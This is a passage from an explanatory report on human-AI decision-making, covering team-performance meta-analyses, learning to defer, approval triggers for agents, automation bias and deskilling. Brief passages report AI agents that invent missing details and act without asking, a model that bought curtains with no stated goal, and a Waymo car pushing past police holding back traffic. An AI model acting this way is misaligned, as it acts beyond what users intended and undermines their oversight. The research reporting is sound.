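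In the 2024 analysis, the result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A person who is usually right also has more chances to correct the AI when the two disagree.

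The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose from a fixed list of options (−0.27). When people had to create something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Rostering a ward involves both kinds of task, since a head nurse picks from fixed shifts but may also invent an arrangement that nobody has listed.

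### Dividing the work

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. Both did the whole task, and the person then had to choose between two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments instead gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three produced four results, which averaged +0.22, but four results are far too few to rule out chance.

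The 2026 analysis, which contains more studies of this kind, found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two. If dividing the work made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one found against the better of the two would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

That is suggestive but not strong evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. The people who ran those studies may also have chosen to divide the work in tasks that split easily. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and ask for experiments that test it directly.

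Another way to divide the work is for the machine to narrow the options and the person to choose among them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people play a game of fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out while the fire spread at random. An AI agent trained on the game scored every possible move, and the player could choose only among moves that scored close to the best.

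A single setting controlled how close a move's score had to be to the best move's score for the player to be allowed to choose it. At one extreme, the player could put out any burning square, and at the other, the AI in effect made every decision. With the best setting, players lost about 30 per cent less forest than people playing without help, and 2.3 per cent less than the AI playing alone.

The gain over the AI is small, but it came in a task where the AI was much better than people alone, the kind of task where the meta-analyses found losses. The players did not have to judge when to trust the machine, because the system had already removed the moves it rated poorly. Removing moves also limits the method in open-ended situations, because a player who knew that people were trapped beside a square the AI had ruled out could not save them. The toy game had fixed rules, so no such surprise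 could arise.

### Limits of the averages

The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies in English, so most of its experiments probably used older models than those available in late 2026. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish only their successes. AI agents did nearly all the work of the analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different company agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after reading them in full, and it found no errors in the numbers taken from another 30 papers.

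Both analyses make the team look slightly worse than it is. They compare it with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the machine, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. When the researchers left out the eight most unusual experiments, the 2026 figure moved from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly negative.

The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when the machine makes mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Researchers told participants the correct answer in only 10 of the 74 papers.

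Results with such feedback averaged +0.12 relative to the better of the person or the machine alone, and results without it averaged −0.17, though either figure could be due to chance. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets them learn which explanations to believe.

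As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs where people work with automated planners. A head nurse who changes a roster seldom learns what would have happened under the original.

### When both make the same mistakes

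If a person and a machine fail on the same cases, neither can correct the other. Byun and Wilder examined this for forecasts, where a person can move their own forecast part of the way towards the machine's. They assumed that the person does not know exactly how good the machine is, as is common when models change every few months.

A simplified version shows the main idea. Suppose that a head nurse and a program both forecast tomorrow's admissions. The typical size of the nurse's error is σ₁, the typical size of the program's error is σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. It is positive if the two tend to be too high on the same days, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If the nurse gives a small weight *w* to the program's forecast, the average squared error changes by about

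−2*w*σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂)

The forecast therefore improves only if ρσ₂ is smaller than σ₁.

When ρ is zero or negative, giving the program's forecast some small weight always helps, however inaccurate the program is. The nurse needs only a rough limit on how bad it might be to choose a safe weight. When ρ is positive, the nurse has to know more about how the program's errors compare with the nurse's own. With the correlation of 0.96 for questions about future events, the program helps only if its errors are less than about 1.04 times the size of the nurse's. With the correlation of 0.22 for social-science experiments, its errors can be up to 4.5 times as large.

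The difficulty comes from uncertainty, since a nurse who knew all three quantities exactly could benefit from almost any new information in the program's forecast. Byun and Wilder compare the result only with what the person achieves alone, so their conditions guarantee augmentation but not necessarily complementarity, which also requires beating the machine alone.

They also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions, for example by asking the models to correct likely human errors or to consider what others had missed. Only one attempt made the correlation between the models' errors and people's errors negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the social-science experiments moved it from 0.22 to −0.34. The models' own forecasts got worse, with a squared error about 23 per cent higher, but they improved people's forecasts more. Combining the two,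 after a statistical correction to people's forecasts, cut the squared error by 6.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent under the ordinary instructions.

A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a person. To build models that work well with people, developers would have to train them partly on how much they add to what people already know, as Byun and Wilder recommend.

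### Doctors against a diagnostic system

In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was much more accurate than generalist physicians. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right on 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and the physicians were right on 36.1 per cent. On 325 emergency cases, the system was right on 80.3 per cent and the physicians on 46.8 per cent.

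*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test with the 304 difficult cases. The doctor or the AI asks questions, orders medical tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the case file and reveals only what they ask for.

The study compared doctors alone with AI alone. It did not test doctors working with the system, so it provides no evidence on whether the two together would do better or worse than either alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* also reports that the doctors worked individually, with reference materials, and that the comparison left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such cases.

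The scores show how hard it would be for a doctor and the system together to beat the system alone on these cases. If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, a doctor would be right and the system wrong on about 18 of the 304 cases, while the system would be right and the doctor wrong on about 162. A doctor who correctly overrode the system on all 18 would cancel the gain by also rejecting 18 of those 162 right answers. Doctors probably find many of the same cases difficult as the system does, which would leave fewer than 18 to gain.

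But the design also removes the advantage that the argument for human judgement relies on, because the doctors and the AI could learn only what was in the case file. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is frightened of a relative in the room, or hear something the patient has told nobody else. Microsoft plans to assess the system with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their normal care. The plan is to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, which would still not show how well doctors do when they use the system.

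### Better than either can still be bad

Ferrario and colleagues criticise complementarity as a goal because it measures only relative accuracy. It is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable decision. If a person is right 30 per cent of the time, a machine 35 per cent and the two together 40 per cent, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong in most cases. A machine that never errs makes complementarity impossible, although a hospital that followed it would always decide correctly.

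A combination that does better on average can also do worse for a minority. Suppose that a person and a machine, each working alone, are right for 80 per cent of patients in every subgroup. Together, they are right for 85 per cent of 900 patients from the majority and 60 per cent of 100 from a minority. The combination gives 825 right answers instead of 800, but minority patients were better off with either the person or the machine alone.

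The definition also leaves out the size of the gain, the effort it takes, and the harm a wrong answer does. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists gained 359 right answers over 10,580 judgements, or one for about every 29 clips they looked at again with the AI's advice. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how long the second look takes and how much harm a wrong answer does.

Ferrario and colleagues propose using a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, together with evidence that the process measures the right thing, that users have suitable training, and that somebody checks the results after an update. A patient could then reasonably accept a joint diagnosis without knowing how the doctor and the machine had reached it. This is sensible, but it means that a single team score, even a good one, shows much less than researchers often suggest.

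The formal test also requires tasks with known right answers, and disputes such as who should cover a shift have none. Experimenters have usually written down all the options beforehand too. Such tasks leave little room for a person to supply an unforeseen fact or an unstated expectation. The meta-analyses are strong evidence that people are poor at choosing between their own answer and a machine's on well-defined questions, but much weaker evidence about a ward where the decisive fact is in nobody's records.

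Researchers can sometimes fill the gap by asking experts or the people affected to judge the result, but the conclusion may then depend on whom they ask. Suppose a head nurse overrules the planner 12 times in a year about who should cover a shift at short notice. Nurses with children think 8 of the changes were right, while those without children think 4 were. Human Correction then holds only if the parents are the judges, so the hospital would have to decide whose opinion counts before it could tell whether the head nurse was improving the roster.

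## Which decisions should a machine hand to a person?

A head nurse who checks every shift against the planner has to decide each time whether to trust their own judgement or the planner's answer, and people often decide this badly. The hospital could instead let the planner settle most shifts and pass only some to the head nurse, but somebody then has to decide which ones. Engineers call the general problem of dividing a job between people and machines function allocation.

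### Lists of who does what

The oldest method is a fixed list of what people and machines each do better. In 1951 Paul Fitts and a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, compared the two one attribute at a time. They judged machines better in speed, power, consistency and exact memory, and people better at recognising patterns, coping with variation and reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions.

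Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorts tasks into four levels by the kind of thinking they need. Three come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, and Cummings added the fourth, expertise.

| Level | Example from flying | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping the aircraft at the right height and speed | The machine, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rules | Finding and following the procedure for a warning light | Possibly the machine, if the rules are well tested |
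| Knowledge | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after the engines failed, as a captain did in 2009 | A person, with a machine to organise the data |
| Expertise | Judgement gained from handling many different failures | A person, with a machine as a teammate |

Uncertainty increases down the table, which gives the scheme a rationale that Fitts's list lacked. Machines do well where sensors report the situation accurately and feedback corrects errors, and worse where the situation is vague and nobody has written down the variables that matter.

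Both schemes are now partly out of date. Fitts's list rated machines poor at recognising patterns, but phones now unlock by recognising a face. Cummings wrote in 2014 that computers could not yet reason at the knowledge level, and placed medical diagnosis among the tasks for experts. In Microsoft's 2026 study, an AI system diagnosed difficult cases correctly more than twice as often as generalist physicians. Cummings also thought it would be extremely hard for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures, and that example has held up better. In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

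Somebody could update the lists every year, but they would still sort kinds of task, and often only particular cases are difficult. Rostering a ward, for example, is a single kind of task that involves hundreds of routine shifts and, occasionally, a shift for a nurse whose father is dying on the ward.

A list can also lead designers to automate whatever a machine can do and leave people the rest. Collins (2017), in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, quotes the designer Don Norman's objection that the remaining work suits people badly. They have to watch a machine for hours, then take over without warning when the task becomes too hard for it. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected because of faulty airspeed readings, and the pilots crashed an otherwise working aircraft.

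### The sum behind a handover

Instead of assigning whole tasks, a designer can let the machine decide case by case whether to pass a decision to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral. The machine should hand over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of review.

Suppose a mistake costs 1,000, a review costs 15, and the person is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Handing over a case then has an expected cost of 15 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 25. If the machine has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected cost of deciding alone is 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, so it should hand the case over. If its chance of being wrong is 2 per cent, the expected cost of deciding alone is 20, so it should keep the case.

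In general, if the machine is wrong with probability *p*, the person with probability *q*, a mistake costs *L* and a review costs *c*, the machine should hand over when

*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

With these figures the threshold is 2.5 per cent. It moves with the stakes:

| Cost of a mistake | Hand over when the machine's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.15% |
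| 100,000 | 1.015% |

Higher stakes lower the error rate at which a machine should hand a decision to a person, but never below the person's own error rate of 1 per cent. If the machine is wrong in only half a per cent of cases, handing over makes the expected result worse, however high the stakes. There may still be other reasons to have a person decide, such as doubt about the half per cent figure or the need for someone to answer for the outcome.

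The same calculation can be used to choose between reviewers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert their own error penalty and fixed fee. Suppose a junior colleague has a fee of 5 and is wrong 3 per cent of the time, while the head nurse has a fee of 15 and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The junior colleague is the better choice when the penalty for a mistake is 100 (a total of 8 against 16), and the head nurse is better when it is 1,000 (25 against 35).

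Because the sum depends on the machine's chance of error in each case, average accuracy is a poor guide to which machine works best. Suppose one machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and rates its chance of error at 10 per cent every time. It should hand over all 100 cases, at a cost of 2,500. Another is wrong in 15, but all 15 are among 30 cases that it marks as doubtful. It hands over those 30, at a cost of 750, and gets the other 70 right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, prove a similar result for people who receive a machine's advice along with its confidence. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a moving display, and did better when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

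The person's error rate also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. If the reviewer's error rate in the example rises from 1 to 3 per cent over a shift, a handover costs 45, and the machine should keep cases where its own chance of error is 4 per cent, which it would have handed over earlier in the shift. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to the person's recent record. It beat methods that assume the expert's performance is constant, though the experts in the tests were simulated. The system also has to learn whether the person's recent decisions were right, and on a ward nobody may find out for weeks, if ever.

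### Training a machine to defer

Nobody can write down the chance of error for every possible case, so researchers train programs to estimate it. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied programs that decline to answer when they are unsure, often with a fixed penalty for each refusal. This approach does not account for who answers instead.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the loss expected from the person's decision, and calls this learning to defer. In one example, a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, often misses the kind without pigment. If the program deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would hand every such case to a doctor. But if the doctor misses that kind even more often, the program should decide. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients,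 a less biased program should decide more of that group's cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a program to either answer a case itself or pass it to an expert. For each past case, the training data contain the facts, the right answer and the expert's answer. The program treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards it for the right answer, and also for "defer" whenever the expert was right.

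Mozannar and Sontag explain why it can be a mistake to train the best possible program first and then compare its confidence with the expert's. Suppose that a doctor always diagnoses 600 of 1,000 patients correctly and is right about 60 per cent of the other 400. A simple program trained on everyone might be right for 70 per cent of each group. If the doctor takes the first group and the program takes the second, they get 600 + 280 = 880 diagnoses right. A program trained from the start to leave the first group to the doctor can fit the second group alone. If that raises its accuracy there to 95 per cent, the total rises to 600 + 380 = 980.

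Training the two parts together is difficult. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied the simplest version, with one linear rule for answering and another for deferring. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair of rules that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even when some pair would make no mistakes. Most computer scientists think NP and RP are different, because if they were equal, a huge class of problems that seem to have no fast randomised solutions would have them. Without the option to defer, a perfect linear rule is easy to find if one exists.

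The proof concerns finding the rules, not applying them, and it covers the worst possible data, so hospitals may still be able to find good rules for their own cases. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method for problems of moderate size and a faster approximate one that did well on a wide range of data. The exact method can cap the share of cases handed over, which matters because reviewers have limited time. If 200 cases a day pass the test for a handover and reviewers can manage 50, the machine should send the 50 with the largest expected saving.

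### Unfamiliar cases

The method depends on the machine's estimate of its own error, which is based on cases like those it trained on. In a situation unlike its training, a machine may estimate a 2 per cent chance of error when the true chance is 30 per cent. It then compares an expected loss of 20 for keeping the case with 25 for handing it over, and keeps the case, although the real expected loss is 300.

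A few such cases can cancel the benefit. Suppose the machine always reports a 2 per cent chance of error, and this is correct except in a fraction *f* of cases, where the true chance is 30 per cent. Its average loss is 20 + 280*f*, which is higher than the loss from handing over every case once *f* exceeds about 1.8 per cent, or one case in 56. This generously assumes that the person is still wrong only 1 per cent of the time in the strange cases.

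Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect unfamiliar cases. One way is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and hand a case to a person when the copies disagree. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five methods of estimating uncertainty with two forms of learning to defer. The models had to recognise glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. If a method hands over the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it hands over more.

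For both forms of learning to defer, accuracy rose at first and then fell. One had learned to hand over mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the images, it handed over images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it got wrong. Most of the uncertainty methods did better, but they were overconfident, and a tiny change in the threshold could make them hand over everything.

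Blur and noise are mild kinds of unfamiliarity. The researchers also tried photographs from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. No model classified them acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. But a clinic that buys a new camera needs a system that hands nearly every photograph to a person until somebody retrains it, and the study does not show whether any of the methods would do so.

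Detectors of this kind flag unusual inputs, so they miss cases where the input looks ordinary but lacks the decisive fact. The nurse with the dying father had an ordinary record, so ten copies of the planner would all have made the same shift assignment.

### Do agents ask?

An agent can fill such a gap by asking a person. A question is a small handover that takes a moment of the person's time instead of a full review, so it should be worthwhile more often. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three kinds. The agents ask, state an assumption and continue, or continue without any sign of having noticed the vagueness.

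The evidence is that AI agents ask people for too little information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. In another, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem grew as conversations got longer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training, which mostly teaches models to answer rather than to judge when they need to know more.

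Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran a direct test. They gave five models the same tasks in three forms: complete, damaged with a chance to ask, and damaged with no chance to ask. In a set of simulated science experiments, for example, the full task might require the agent to put a substance in the red box if it melts above 150°C and in the green box otherwise. The damaged version mentioned only "the box". If the agent asked a relevant question, it received the full task. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 150 runs in each form, were:

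| Setting | Success, full task | Success, damaged, could ask | Success, damaged, could not ask | Runs with no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Science experiments | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| Online shopping | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |

In the science experiments, the model failed 62 tasks when the description was damaged and it could ask questions, though it had completed the same tasks from the full description. It asked nothing in 59 of those failures, and in some of them it simply chose a box. Every run in which it did ask a question led to the full task. As with the unstated customs in group chats, its difficulty was noticing that something was missing.

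The five models asked no question in 82.2 per cent of the 2,250 damaged runs where they had a chance to ask. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because some damage did little harm. An agent can work out that "kettle shelf" means "put a kettle in the shelf", for example, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the household chores nearly as well without asking.

In a harsher version, Liu and colleagues replaced the entire task with "xxxx", leaving only the record of earlier steps. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3 per cent of its household responses. When the earlier steps suggested an obvious next one, such as opening a cupboard it had just walked up to, it acted in 99.7 per cent of responses, compared with 28.9 per cent when they left a choice open. Some models noted that the task was missing but acted anyway. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user had not stated a goal, concluded that grey must be the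 right colour because it had already selected grey, and bought the curtains.

Telling agents to ask for clarification is not enough to make them ask well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only an instruction to ask either questioned every request or asked things too vague to recover what was missing. They propose training that rewards a model for asking only when the request is ambiguous, and for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. Training can also reduce the burden on users. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The experiment used a simulated user, so it does not show how many questions a busy programmer would tolerate.

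### Criteria that ignore the machine's confidence

If a machine can be wrong about its own chance of error, and agents often fail to notice what they lack, designers need some triggers that work whatever the machine reports. Singapore's government published a set of them in January 2026, in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the framework is guidance for organisations that use agents. It recommends requiring a person's approval in four situations:

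- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance.
- **Limits set by the user**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

None of the four depends on how sure the agent is. In its announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry (MDDI) says the approval points are meant to make people "meaningfully accountable" for agents. This answers the objection that a person may be less accurate than the machine in a high-stakes case, but only if the reviewer can still exercise judgement and the law makes clear who is responsible for the result.

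Irreversibility is the most useful of these triggers because it affects the cost of a mistake, which a designer can estimate without consulting the machine. If undoing a wrong password reset costs 15, the same as a review, the threshold for a handover is 101 per cent, so review is never worthwhile. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 and added the example of Dayos, a software company that rated each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check it. An agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not act on the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licences but gives no error rates, so the example shows how to apply the criteria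 but not how well they work.

An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The hospital can change the roster until the shift starts, but if nobody mentions the father, the nurse works the night. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The May revision suggests blocking an agent's action when its supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. That is sensible for deleting a database, but an automated van that stops at the roadside on a hot day to wait for approval will ruin the insulin. Designers must decide for each kind of action whether stopping or continuing is the safer default.

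Novelty is harder to use because somebody has to define what counts as unusual. Comparing a route with the median is better than asking the agent, since the comparison works even when the agent is confident. It will also stop a van that takes a longer route because a bridge is closed, but a person can resolve that with one approval. The more serious problem is that it misses ordinary actions in extraordinary circumstances. A van driving its usual route to the clinic triggers no request for approval, even if the clinic has lost its electricity. Tencent's coding tool, another of the framework's examples, covers part of this gap by asking for approval again when a command the user has already allowed reappears in a suspicious form.

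Disputes over aims are missing from Singapore's list. The deferral sum does not apply to them, because it requires a probability of error and these questions have no agreed right answer. Handing each such case to whoever is on duty would only replace the machine's arbitrary answer with a person's. It makes more sense to refer the question once to a body that the staff accept, and let the planner apply the ruling. Cases should go back to that body only when someone contests the ruling or it plainly does not fit. The machine does not need to estimate its own uncertainty for this, but someone has to mark the disputed questions beforehand.

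The remaining criterion is who bears the result. A spending limit set by the user works well when the money is the user's own, but badly when the loss falls on someone else, because whoever sets the threshold tends to count only their own costs. Suppose a bad shift costs the hospital 100 but costs everyone affected, including the nurse, a total of 1,000. With a 4 per cent chance of error, the hospital's expected cost is 4 if the planner decides and 16 if the case is reviewed, so the hospital lets the planner decide. When the nurse's loss is included, the expected costs are 40 and 25, so the case should go to a person.

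That person could be the nurse. The shift on the father's ward would not have met the other criteria, because it was routine, anyone could have reversed it, and nobody disputed it. But the planner could send each draft roster to the people on it and let them refuse a shift without giving a reason, perhaps a limited number of times a year. This would take each nurse a few seconds, and the draft would reach the one person certain to know about the father. Somebody would still have to find cover, and at two in the morning that would probably be the head nurse.

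## Can a person in the loop still exercise judgement?

When an automated planner hands a case over to a person, that person has to be able to judge it. The head nurse looking for cover at two in the morning may not have built a roster by hand for three years, and may have approved the last two hundred drafts without a change. Many organisations require a "human in the loop", a person who must decide or approve before the machine's output takes effect. They assume that this person still has the skill, information and attention to disagree with that output.

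### Ironies of automation

The classic reasons for doubting that a person in the loop can still exercise judgement come from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about the people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.
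2. Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Experts who have only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again.
3. Taking over also needs knowledge of what is happening now. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
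4. A fault that defeats the machine is probably unusual, so it demands more skill than average.
5. Automation therefore leaves people the hardest cases and takes away the practice and knowledge they need for them.

Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no good way of telling which of its decisions to accept.

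The first supervisors of an automated system can hide these problems because they learned the work by doing it, but their successors will not have that experience. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked at three fields that depend on complex technology and found that the ironies persisted.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a hospital ward. Some industrial faults develop in seconds, but there are usually hours to fix a bad roster, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. A head nurse also learns about colleagues by working beside them, and an automated planner does not change that. But a nurse who requests a swap on a screen probably won't mention a sick father, as they might have done by telephone. A planner erodes judgement most where people developed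 it by doing the task that the planner has taken over.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies whether language models trust their own software tools too much, summarises the research on people. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

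*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent among the least experienced and about 46 per cent among the most experienced.

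In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school tested people's reliance on a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people's first thought is 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

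In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half the questions, and they followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers they received. Those with access to it were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77 per cent against 65), although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem, where the person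 still does the reasoning.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how far people surrendered their judgement, because many would have given the assistant's wrong answer anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. When the assistant was wrong, people missed almost a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

The same figures show that the assistant could be useful. If it is right for a fraction *a* of questions, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their score in per cent is:

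31.5 + 39.5*a*

This is higher than the score of people working alone once *a* passes about 0.36. But once *a* passes about 0.52, people would score higher by copying every answer. With an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would score about 67 per cent, because they often would not consult it. People can therefore benefit from a machine on average and still be poor at catching its mistakes, which is the job of a person in the loop.

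In the second experiment, with a limit of 30 seconds a question, people who used the assistant at least twice were right on only 12.1 per cent of the questions where it was wrong, against 20.4 per cent without the limit. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others, but still accepted most of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often. Because the same people received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

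The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a completed form to reject therefore makes wrong approvals more likely.

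People can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92. In another trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors, so such training does not remove the problem of bad advice.

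### Do skills fade?

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. A Polish study that Sánchez reviews looked at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these before they began using the software routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall.

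A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
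|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After they lost access to it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no different from before they had used it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to cast doubt on a loss as big as the Polish one. The odds of finding a growth fell by about 27 per cent in Poland. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and the experienced Norwegians each did only about 180 colonoscopies with the software. Among the beginners, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies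 in the last phase.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrower skill than deciding what a ward needs. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on work with language models in which fluent assistance left people feeling they understood the material well when they had learned least. The concern here is that people never acquire a skill, which Bainbridge also worried about for later generations of operators.

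### Agents that fail quietly

An agent that works through dozens of steps by itself is harder to supervise than a program that gives one answer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, quote a Reddit user who watched an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than it would have taken the user alone. They study "delegation failures", in which an agent is able to do a task but does it differently from what the user expected.

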